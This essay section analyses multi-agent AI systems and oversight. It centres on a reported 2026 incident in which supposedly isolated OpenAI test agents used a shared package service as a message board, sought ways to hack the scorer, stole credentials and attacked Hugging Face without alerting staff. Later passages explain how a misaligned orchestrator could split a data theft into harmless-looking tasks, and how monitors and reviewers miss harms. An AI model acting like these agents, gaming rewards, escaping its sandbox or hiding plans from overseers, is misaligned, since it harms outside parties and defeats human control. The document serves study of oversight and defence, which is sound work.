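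Mixing different models can help on some tasks. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared how well Claude, GPT and Gemini did on several optimization problems. Their results were positively correlated on a route-planning problem, at about 0.4 to 0.5, but negatively correlated on a molecule-design problem, where one model tended to do well when another did badly. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that mixed teams agreed less in debates and had a somewhat higher effective number of independent members than teams made of copies of one model.

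Mixed teams also have drawbacks. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that all six mixed teams coordinated worse in a cooperative game than teams of identical models, by 3.3 percentage points on average, though most did better on the basic tasks. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested small open models and found that mixed teams did worse than the better of their two models alone in six of eight comparisons. Members of mixed teams also gave in to one another about as often as members of teams of identical models.

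A different model is probably best used as the reviewer, since that role needs little coordination with the workers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that agents give their first verdicts without seeing anyone else's, so that they don't copy a bad one. It also recommends shortening the history that agents see, since false agreement tends to build up over many rounds.

Mixing different models may reduce copying more than it reduces shared mistakes, because models differ so much in how readily they copy. In the formula from Hu and colleagues, replacing half the coders with equally capable ones that never cheat would halve *R* from 1.25 to 0.63, so cheating would decline instead of growing. Nobody in these studies tested this, and a model that resists one kind of cheat may copy another.

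Even a team of only honest models would have left Vaid's faulty test in place. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault every time, but a report helps only if it reaches someone who can correct the test. Just adding a note about the fault to the record cut GPT-4.1's copying from 86% to 44%.

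## What happened when isolated OpenAI agents found a shared service

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers in the copying experiments gave agents a shared record to read, whereas OpenAI's agents made their own. The incident is therefore a test of how well separation holds when designers overlook a link between agents.

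OpenAI and a group of outside researchers both published accounts on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) uses a copy of the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work to reconstruct how they organized themselves. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but could remove confidential details from their report. OpenAI's technical report covers the security failures and the company's response.

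### The link between the sandboxes

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI gave every agent its own sandbox, a virtual computer with no direct internet access, and permitted no contact between agents. The permitted messages followed the independent pattern, in which each agent sends one result to a scorer.

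A map of shared resources would have shown all the sandboxes connected to one internal service, Artifactory. OpenAI let agents use it to fetch the standard software packages they sometimes need. Artifactory did not keep its users apart, so agents could see traces of what others had fetched, and the permission they needed to install packages also let them leave notes.

If 20,000 agents are each linked to a package service where they can leave notes for the rest, the service connects about 200 million pairs of agents. Each link looks harmless because it joins an agent to a piece of software rather than to another agent.

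On the evening of July 8, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and left a note asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Those 1,200 would be 6% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, and a smaller share if it launched more. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

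Within hours, the agents on the board worked out how to get any flag without doing the task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, which led them to believe the scorer would also check how they got the flag. They spent days looking for a way around that check, and the attack on Hugging Face began mainly as a search for clues about the scorer.

Wijk and colleagues found that the check did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, which made it hard for the others to learn whether a cheat had worked. The agents' false belief that the check existed misdirected much otherwise competent work, as the misread chart did in the manufacturing example.

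### Leaders that nobody appointed

OpenAI had not put one agent in charge of the others, but a partial hierarchy formed anyway. After the attack, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted an outsider who assumed that OpenAI had appointed a lead agent and asked whether this "top-level agent" had known about the hacking.

About ten hours after the first note, a second agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget joined the board. PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes, and the newcomer began coordinating other agents' work because it saw "too many duplicate efforts". Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share started near 20% and fell to about 5% as other coordinators became busier.

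Agents that accepted the coordinator's assignments often delegated parts of them to other agents. Some projects had three levels, in which the coordinator appointed a recruiter and the recruiter persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing. One of these agents believed that the coordinator expected the sacrifice and reasoned, "We should obey collective."

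Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The coordinator could also reach that many agents without much of a hierarchy. If each agent received four assignments and one in ten came from the coordinator, 34% of agents would have received at least one from it directly. The recruiters are better evidence of a chain of command than this sample is.

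Agents other than the main coordinator led most of the attack on Hugging Face. PHASEONE10841 prompted the search for a way in, another agent found working credentials, and a third took charge of much of the attack after making its own breakthrough. The main coordinator sent some assignments but seems to have lost interest when they turned up nothing useful. The board therefore had several overlapping, temporary hierarchies, and an agent could become a leader by making a discovery or having the budget to keep going.

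Most agents joined the attack without needing an order. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% took part. Wijk and colleagues counted every motive expressed in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 hoped to learn about the scorer, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Apparently, more agents joined because they had heard of a promising lead than because the hierarchy directed them to.

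These figures are rough. The researchers used AI analysts to read most of the transcripts, and suspected that these analysts overstated how well the group coordinated. The analysts also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack.

Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the researchers could not establish why. All 11 agents the analysts ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by then, and activity fell sharply. This is weak evidence that removing the leaders stops such a group, because many ordinary agents stopped too and the attack had not produced what the agents wanted. By July 13 another agent was coordinating work, and over the following week agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems.

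### Holds, vetoes and a 40-second deadline

The agents adopted conventions for managing shared work. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a proposal and STOP to call for something to end, and an "owner" was in charge of a file or project. These conventions sometimes worked well. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate with a copy looked up how the team had handled a similar case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected, for which the owner later thanked it.

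A veto also worked when one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another agent rejected the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent dropped it. The veto apparently came from the agent that had supplied the credentials for the attack. It ruled out one tactic but did not change the group's goal, so a veto offers little protection when every agent that might use it shares the same bad goal.

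At other times the signals failed. One agent announced a high-stakes step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and went ahead when nobody replied. Some agents ignored holds, and one complained that somebody had overwritten its files after it had asked others to wait. Another accidentally posted under the wrong name and triggered an unintended action.

On July 13, agents began signing messages to prove who had sent them. At least 19 adopted the scheme, though one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. As in the Byzantine generals problem, a signature could show which agent had given an order, but not whether that agent was authorized to give it.

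OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorized. Another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and continued. The second agent's lack of any right to authorize the action mattered more than its identity. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the agents talked as if they were in a hierarchy, where any reviewer could block an action, but often acted as a polyarchy, where one approval was enough.

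### A tribe or a swarm

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents, which many people called a swarm, behaved as a tribe. In a swarm, such as a flock of birds, members react to their neighbours without a leader or a shared script. Members of a tribe build up common knowledge, make sacrifices for the group and maintain institutions that outlast them. Morris's evidence includes the agents' commands, their costly experiments and the signatures that served as identity badges.

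Whether such a group is a swarm or a tribe could affect how to stop it. Morris notes that a swarm has no leader to remove, but that a few compromised members can lead it astray. If a tribe depends on its accumulated knowledge, defenders should cut off access to its records. A later set of agents rediscovered the board after July 13 and adopted the signing scheme that the first set had left there, which supports the view that the group depended on accumulated knowledge.

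Other evidence fits less well. Most agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour mentioned no assignment, which looks fairly swarm-like. Copies of one model can also arrive at the same convention independently. Two agents set up personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and Wijk and colleagues think the second agent had not seen the first one's mailbox. OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents, although Morris describes the group's behaviour as spontaneous.

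Deleting the records had also failed once before. When OpenAI rebuilt the service on July 6, it erased an earlier message board that agents had been using, but a new board appeared two days later. OpenAI reports that the agents behind the new board had been through training while the earlier one was in use. Their model may have learned during that training to look for such channels, and erasing messages would not undo that.

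### What OpenAI's staff noticed

People at OpenAI came across the agents' communication well before the attack:

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to use the board in June |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
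| July 4–5 | Heavy agent traffic brought the service down, and responders found that someone had taken administrative control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity involving the service's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

The June alert came two weeks before the main attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats it as one of several missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

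By early July, different groups of staff had seen parts of the problem. The team in May had seen an agent using the board, and the responders in June had traced it to ExploitGym. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not realize that supposedly isolated agents were working together. They closed the security holes they knew about and restored a service that all the sandboxes could reach.

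This resembles the weakness of a functional structure, in which only the centre can combine the departments' knowledge. OpenAI notes that such incidents do not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security and can require several specialist teams to respond. It now plans to specify which teams must respond and who may pause a run.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13, before OpenAI knew its agents were involved, and disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

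The agents did not warn anyone either. In all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person. Some thought it was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few agents refused to join the attack because they considered it unethical, but they did not tell OpenAI's staff. A clear way to report problems might have helped, though most of the agents showed no interest in finding one.

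### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: reward hacking, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorization, and adopting other agents' goals.

Training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software got hold of the original, copied it, and earned a high reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

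Because the agents persisted, they had more time to find such shortcuts. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to reach the board.

OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes they carried this habit over to unofficial channels. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same during the training run, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Once agents could read each other's messages, they adopted each other's goals, much as Vaid's agents copied cheats from a shared record.

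This account is plausible, but it is mostly OpenAI's interpretation of its own training records. The outside investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and its researchers could not run the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

One of OpenAI's tests supports the view that models and their instructions matter more than structure. OpenAI's public products add instructions and software that the July agents did not have. With these in place, a model's tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. If the number of attackers had fallen by the same factor, there would have been seven instead of 700. But seven agents with a message board could still share what they found, and OpenAI had left out some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

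### Changes to isolation and monitoring

OpenAI removed the package service from the research sandboxes. It is also moving high-risk work into more strongly isolated virtual machines, with one set of network controls around each sandbox and another around the whole cluster. It plans to restrict more tightly or replace the other services that agents can still reach, so that agents cannot use them to bypass those controls.

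OpenAI now uses AI monitors to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when that model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents.

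OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, since the company improved its ability to spot such behaviour by studying this incident. Responders also made a mistake in June, when they found the message board and still let the run continue. The 30-minute rule addresses that mistake more directly than better monitoring does, because it makes a pause the default when staff are unsure.

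Isolation alone may not be enough as agents improve. Researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

### Lessons for hierarchies and flat systems

The incident is weak evidence about designed hierarchies. OpenAI had not told the coordinators on the board to lead anyone, and they had no duty to check other agents' work and no power to shut an agent down. They made a misbehaving group more effective. An orchestrator with proper checks might have stopped the attack, or it might have adopted the group's goal and directed the attack better. A single case without a comparison cannot show which is more likely.

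The board was also not a fair test of decentralization. The market that Tomašev and colleagues propose would include verified identities, monitored gateways and penalties for bad conduct. The agents on the board had none of these until they improvised signatures on the last day of the attack.

The incident shows that agents may start giving orders even if the designer appoints no orchestrator, so someone who wants a flat system has to keep checking which agents assign the work. It also matters whether the other agents can refuse. On this board they could, and no agent had formal power over another, but agents still deferred to coordinators.

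### Separate services for separate groups

The evidence about shared services is much stronger. OpenAI ran the agents on separate computers but let them all write to one data store. AIG made a similar mistake when it kept its life insurers separate but pooled their securities.

Suppose OpenAI had split 20,000 agents into 100 groups of 200 and given each group its own package service. The services would have connected about 2 million pairs of agents, instead of the 200 million connected by a single shared service. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, the shared service would have had an 86% chance of hosting at least one, open to all 20,000 agents. With separate services, an average of two groups would have had a board, and each board could have reached at most 200 agents.

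The real chance of starting a board was probably higher. PHASEONE10841 did not know that other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, so at least two boards arose independently on the same day. Many of the 100 groups might have ended up with a board. But if the 1,200 agents had been spread evenly, each board would have had about 12 members. The agent that found the Hugging Face credentials could have shared them with 11 others instead of hundreds, and recruiters would have had far fewer agents to ask for sacrifices.

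Separate services would still have left some risks. A hundred copies of the same software have the same flaws, and agents running on the same model may well find those flaws independently. Once agents reached the internet, they could also meet on outside sites, as some did in July. The groups would also have needed separate, restricted routes to the internet, or no internet access.

OpenAI could instead have kept one shared service and stopped agents from leaving anything in it. That would have taken fewer resources than running 100 copies, but agents first noticed one another through traces of ordinary downloads. The service would have had to hide those traces too, or agents might have learned to send messages through their download requests.

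Groups that run at different times also need separation. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrative control. Starting each test with a new, empty service would have kept that material from them.

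## Whether people can follow what the system decides

OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs before the July attack without working out what the agents were doing. One obstacle in any large system is the amount there is to read. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 200 consequential actions a day, such as paying a bill or changing a customer's record, for a total of 200,000. A person who spends 72 seconds on each action can review 400 in an eight-hour day, or 0.2% of the total. Reviewing them all would take 500 people, one for every two agents.

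A random sample of 0.2% of the day's actions is usually enough to find a common fault. If 1,000 of the actions are harmful, the sample has an 86% chance of including at least one. If only 10 are harmful, the chance is 2%.

People who review actions one at a time can also miss harm that several actions cause together. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested ten AI models on simulated office work. In one test, service agents in five roles could each pay an unhappy customer up to $20 without approval, but company policy capped the total at $40 a quarter. In 47 of 60 runs, the agents together broke the cap, although every payment was within the agent's own limit. In one run, the billing agent paid a customer $10 after seeing that the customer had already received $40. The next agent saw the $50 total and paid another $15. Either payment would have looked acceptable to a reviewer who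 didn't have the customer's history, but a simple program that added up the payments would have caught both.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) defines oversight as supervising agents so that people can recognize and address the agents' failures. Fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory suggests that to do this, people must know what the system can do, see its actions, be able to control them and have time to intervene. An organization's structure mainly affects the last three.

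### Spans and layers

Management writers were asking how many subordinates one person could supervise long before AI agents existed. In 1933 Graicunas, a consultant in Paris, argued that the difficulty grows much faster than the number of subordinates. Nickols (2011), in *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas*, explains the count with a supervisor called Tom, who has two subordinates, Dick and Harry. Tom deals with each man alone and with each in the other's presence, which makes four relationships. Tom also has to consider how Dick gets on with Harry and how Harry gets on with Dick, which makes six. With *n* subordinates, the total is

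*n*(2ⁿ⁻¹ + *n* − 1).

This comes to 100 for five subordinates and 5,210 for ten. For a thousand agents, it is a number with 304 digits.

Critics dispute the count because it includes every possible relationship, even those that take up none of the supervisor's time. Of the 5,210 relationships for ten subordinates, 5,110 come from pairing each subordinate with every possible group of the others. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974) adds that the limit does not apply to repetitive work that a supervisor can control through each worker's output figures. A hundred agents that label photographs separately may well be easier to supervise than five that edit the same program.

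In the 1946 essay *The Proverbs of Administration*, Herbert Simon objected more broadly that principles of management often come in contradictory pairs, with no basis in the theory for choosing between them. For example, giving each supervisor fewer subordinates means adding levels of management, so a matter goes through more people before anyone acts on it.

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, modelled the cost of those extra levels. Each level carries out only a fraction α of what the level above intended, so αᵏ of the intention is left after *k* levels. If α is 90%, then 59% survives five levels. For a system with 1,000 workers, the choice looks like this:

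| Subordinates per supervisor | Supervisors needed | Levels an instruction passes down | Share of the intention that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 251 | 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 111 | 3 | 73% |
| 32 | 33 | 2 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 90% |

Sending every agent the original instructions prevents much of the information loss as instructions pass down the hierarchy, but information is still lost as reports pass back up, because the person at the top cannot read everything that 1,000 workers report.

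### Passing up only the exceptions

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) explains how a hierarchy can work with very few people at the top. Workers learn to solve the common problems and refer the rest to specialists, who refer whatever they cannot solve to someone more expert, so the people who know the most spend their time on the hardest cases.

Suppose each agent handles a share *q* of its 200 daily actions alone and refers the others to a person who can review 400. That person can supervise

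400/(200(1 − *q*)) = 2/(1 − *q*)

agents. The answer is two agents if they refer everything, 20 if they handle 90% alone, and 1,000 only if they handle 99.8%. Lead agents make this easier. If 1,000 workers refer 4% of their actions to the leads, or 8,000 a day, and the leads settle 95% of those, 400 reach the person.

This works only if agents recognize the cases they should refer. In another test by Ma and colleagues, an employee's assistant asked a question of a specialist agent that could open confidential records. The specialist had a way to ask what the employee was allowed to see, but it never did so in 90 runs, and restricted information reached the employee in 70 of them. The specialist had been told to trust its colleague and give complete answers, which made leaks likely, but a real company might well give similar instructions.

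A person who waited for agents to report exceptions would not have learned of these leaks, just as a supervisor does not detect failures that give no signal. Ma and colleagues then changed the software to send the employee's permissions with the request, and no restricted information leaked in 20 further runs. Software should therefore enforce the rule where a firm can write down what counts as an exception.

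### Summaries from a hierarchy

A person overseeing a central hierarchy can start with the orchestrator's summary. This saves a lot of time, but the orchestrator chooses what to include, and a misaligned one can leave out anything that might alarm the reader.

Honest agents can distort a summary too. Ma and colleagues had agents in six roles handle a customer's request for an 18% discount. A finance manager had said in a meeting that they personally leaned towards granting it, but nobody had approved it. The first agent's summary dropped the manager's hedging in 137 of 146 cases. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email to the customer misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

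When two internal records disagreed, the agent that merged them chose the version implying a firmer commitment in 41 of 50 cases, and it never flagged the contradiction. Telling agents to prefer the less committal version reduced false emails from 9 in 30 runs to 5, with no change in the number of emails sent. Adding more fields about approval to the sales record seemed to make the problem worse, with 12 false emails in 30 runs. These samples are small, but nothing in them suggests that a more detailed record would make reports more accurate.

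Authority can also affect what reviewers look at. In a third test, agents reviewed a service outage after receiving a report that wrongly blamed an outside supplier. When the report came from an intern, 1.7% of reviewers publicly blamed the supplier, compared with 20% when it came from a vice-president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings. Reviewers also checked less evidence when the report came from the vice-president. Across all versions of the test, 42 of the 480 reviewers opened none of the records that showed the true cause, and all 42 reached the wrong conclusion.

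A follow-up with 48 runs tested the vice-president's title separately from power over the reviewer. Power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, while the title alone did not. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so this is only moderate evidence. If the effect is real, an orchestrator that controls its reviewers' budgets may get less scrutiny than it should.

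The worst reviews were those under the powerful vice-president, but they were also the fastest, taking an average of 36 minutes compared with 43 or 44 in the other versions, and they missed the fewest deadlines. A human manager who tracked only speed would have concluded that they were the best.

None of these tests compared a hierarchy with a flat team. They show ways that reports become misleading, some of which, such as careless merging of records, could occur in any structure.

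### Accounts from divisions and logs from a network

A divisional structure lets people compare figures across divisions, as Sloan's uniform accounts did. Suppose the 1,000 agents form ten divisions that do the same kind of work. In nine of them 1% of actions are faulty, and in the tenth 10% are. A person who checks 40 actions from each division will find about four faults in the bad one and usually none or one in each of the others. If the same 400 actions were not labelled by division, the person would find seven or eight faults but could not tell which division to investigate.

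An outside auditor can compare divisions without knowing much about how the agents work, as long as the auditor chooses the sample. Departments are harder to compare, because coders and testers normally make different kinds of mistake. But comparing divisions reveals little if all ten go wrong together, and it can miss harm that crosses their boundaries. If five divisions each paid the same customer $20, every division's accounts would look fine, so the central office would also need totals for each customer.

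A decentralized network has no orchestrator to slant a summary, and people can read the full logs, but the July incident shows that this may not help much. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues obtained were millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 65 working years to read them all.

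Even short messages were hard for people to follow. The agents wrote in strings of abbreviations that seemed to need a lot of context, yet other agents often understood them immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents already shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A complete log that agents understand easily can therefore still be hard for people to read.

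Full logs are still useful for checking a particular claim, and a hierarchy can keep them too. In *InconLens*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of agent systems, who wanted summaries linked to the original records. The researchers built a tool that lines up repeated runs of a centralized system by milestones, such as working out how a database is organized. A developer can see where a failed run departed from a successful one, then open the messages from that point.

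A summary should also name whoever checked the work. In a contract-review test by Ma and colleagues, only one of three possible reviewers could consult the company's policies, and the summary form had no field for the reviewer's identity. The reviewer's identity reached the approving agent in 9 of 240 runs, so the approver usually could not tell whether a clean report came from the one reviewer able to find the most serious problem.

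### AI agents that read for people

Wijk and colleagues describe the AI analysts that read most of their transcripts as "often-unreliable". The work used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much to check thoroughly. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of records.

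The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The analyst's write-up did not make clear that this behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analyst to review the case, it replied that the first may have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

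Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But they did not have that time, and they think an investigation on this scale would have been infeasible without AI, so most of the records would have gone unread.

Ma and colleagues got better results by requiring their AI auditor to support each finding with quotations from the record. Of the 100 records they gave it, 44 contained a known failure, and it identified all 44. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56, though some of these may have been real. A program could locate the cited evidence for 80 of the auditor's 81 findings, compared with 42 of 87 when the same model wrote a free-form report.

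Quotations save a human reader a lot of searching, although a genuine quotation may not support the conclusion drawn from it. The choice of model also matters. An auditor running on Grok 4.20 Reasoning found only 18 of the 44 failures. The records came from small office workflows, so a thousand agents working for days would be a much harder test.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that AI monitors are exposed to the same risks as the agents they watch, and that finding a problem does not prevent it. The first objection applied to the July investigation, where the analysts ran on the same model as some of the attackers and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that some analysts had lied. Using a different model would have reduced that worry, but different models still share many errors.

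### Alerts and samples

An AI monitor can be useful even if people do not trust its conclusions, because its alerts can help them choose which actions to read. Suppose 100 of the day's 200,000 actions are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the harmless ones, producing 2,089 alerts. A person who reads 400 of the flagged actions, chosen at random, will see about 17 harmful ones on average, compared with 0.2 in a random sample of 400 from all the day's actions.

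False alarms are the main limit on how many harmful actions the person sees. If the monitor flagged every harmful action but raised as many false alarms as before, the person would see 19 harmful actions instead of 17. If it still missed a tenth of the harmful actions but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the harmless ones, it would raise 290 alerts, and the person could read them all and see 90 harmful actions.

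Random samples show people some of what the monitor did not flag, but sampling is a slow way to find rare misses. In this example, the monitor misses ten harmful actions a day among the nearly 198,000 it does not flag. A person who sampled 100 unflagged actions a day would come across a harmful one about every 200 days. Planting known faults is a quicker way to measure the monitor, at least for the kinds of fault that testers think of.

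Sampling may also deter misconduct. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) found that Williamson's loss of control need not limit the size of a company if employees cannot tell when someone is checking their work, because they then have a reason to work properly all the time. This assumes that employees want to avoid a penalty. An AI agent would respond the same way only if its training or instructions gave it a similar motive, and random checks would not deter honest mistakes.

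### Whether to limit the number of agents

Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that people can keep track of only a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten", and that large swarms should be outlawed. Davenport does not think a group of human supervisors would be enough. In one of the essay's examples, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier-Stokes problem in mathematics, and could not rule out afterwards that the agents had used the data of a researcher who was close to solving it.

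Others would rely on agents to monitor one another, including a Google DeepMind paper, discussed by Davenport, that calls how to do this an important unsolved problem. The paper cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, for the idea that common governance depends above all on how easy monitoring is. Davenport accepts the principle but concludes that humans must do the monitoring, which means having fewer agents.

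There is good evidence that people struggle to follow a system's decisions even at a modest scale. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on automation and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention. Experienced programmers assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes the tests. People who rely on automation for long enough can also lose the skills they need to spot its mistakes.

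On this view, assuming 400 careful reviews a day is optimistic, and the last hundred may be worth very little. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognize fatigue, giving them work that maintains their skills, and building deliberate pauses into the software.

But the number of agents is a poor measure of how much people have to follow. At 200 consequential actions a day, even ten agents produce five times as many as one person can review. The 1,000 agents that wrote the Fermat proof needed much less human checking, because Lean verified every step and people mainly had to confirm that the agents had proved the right statement. Davenport's limit would ban that run but allow ten agents to send payments unsupervised.

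A legal limit on team size might not have prevented the July attack either. OpenAI had started each agent as a separate run, so the limit would have had to apply to the total number of agents that could reach the same service. Such a limit has some appeal because it is simple and would restrict how far agents could organize themselves without permission.

A firm could instead have people review only the actions that are hardest to undo. If 1% of the 200,000 daily actions were irreversible, such as deleting records or sending large payments, five people could review all 2,000 before they took effect, provided each person really could manage 400 a day. The other 198,000 could go ahead without prior review, and the firm could rely on monitors and samples to find mistakes while they could still be reversed.

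## Who controls the centre, and who can stop the system

If an orchestrator writes every proposal, it determines which actions the human approvers can choose from. The five people who approve 2,000 irreversible actions a day therefore may not control the system that proposes them.

A central hierarchy can fail at the top because the orchestrator is misaligned or because a person gives harmful orders that every agent obeys. Fixing one problem can make the other worse, since agents that always obey their human commander are safer against a rogue orchestrator but more useful to a rogue commander. With decentralization, the worst case is instead a harmful system that nobody can stop.

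### Authority in name only

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate but has to find out which project is best. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and then picks their own favourite, worth *B*. The subordinate finds out with probability *e* and proposes the project it likes best. That project is worth α*B* to the superior on average, where α measures how closely their interests agree. A superior who has learned nothing approves it, since α*B* is better than nothing. Before the cost of investigating, the superior can expect

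*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

Suppose a person can investigate 5% of an orchestrator's plans, the orchestrator always has a plan, and α is 90%. The orchestrator then chooses 95% of the plans, yet the person still gets 90.5% of the best possible result, which looks like good management.

In the model, people also check each subordinate less when they have more subordinates or when α is higher. If the cost of checking rises with the square of the total effort, the attention each subordinate gets is proportional to (1 − α*e*)/*m*, where *m* is the number of subordinates. A person with ten orchestrators checks each a tenth as often as a person with one. Raising α from 50% to 90% cuts checking to a fifth of its earlier level. A misaligned orchestrator could therefore gain real authority by behaving well until people trusted it.

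Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole find that superiors investigate less when a decision cannot wait, and may approve it without checking. A subordinate with a bad project might delay proposing it to leave less time for review, although a late proposal could arouse suspicion.

In a company, this loss of control has a benefit, because subordinates work harder on proposals when they expect the boss not to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should keep its managers somewhat overloaded. An orchestrator presumably needs no such encouragement, so a firm that lets its reviewers become overloaded gives up control and gets less in return.

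Approving blindly makes sense only if a bad plan is no worse than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole briefly consider a project that would cause a loss. In that case an uninformed superior still has some power, because the superior can refuse every proposal until the subordinate proves that it is not the harmful project. Likewise, people who cannot judge an orchestrator's plan to delete a database can refuse it until a separate program has restored the data from a backup.

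### A misaligned orchestrator

An orchestrator can hide a harmful plan by dividing it among workers. To steal customer data, for example, it could ask one worker to copy the database for a backup, another to test the connection to an outside server, and a third to schedule an overnight transfer. Each task is ordinary, so workers that see only their own task have no reason to refuse. Somebody other than the orchestrator therefore has to see the full list of assignments.

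Krier complains that in current coding tools the top agent is "just trusted to delegate everything downstream" and compares relying on a single agent to trusting a supposedly benevolent king. Krier thinks one advantage of separate agents is that engineers can swap any of them or feed it made-up inputs, so any task might be a test. A firm could give a random 5% of its jobs to a second orchestrator running on another model and compare the two orchestrators' assignments.

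Xian and colleagues add that an agent with access to every tool needs a very capable model, which they think makes misaligned behaviour more likely. They suggest spreading the tools among several agents. The risk they describe is a reason to be cautious about putting the strongest model at the top, as Cursor did.

All of these points are arguments rather than experimental results. The closest experiment is probably one in which Huang and colleagues sabotaged both a planner and a problem-solver, and the team of agents got one answer in 50 right. But that planner was set up only to produce wrong answers, and no person was trying to stop it.

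### A person with loyal agents

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, focus on the risk posed by whoever commands the AI systems. Someone who wants to seize power illegitimately has always needed the cooperation of many other people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems do those people's jobs, the would-be ruler no longer needs their cooperation.

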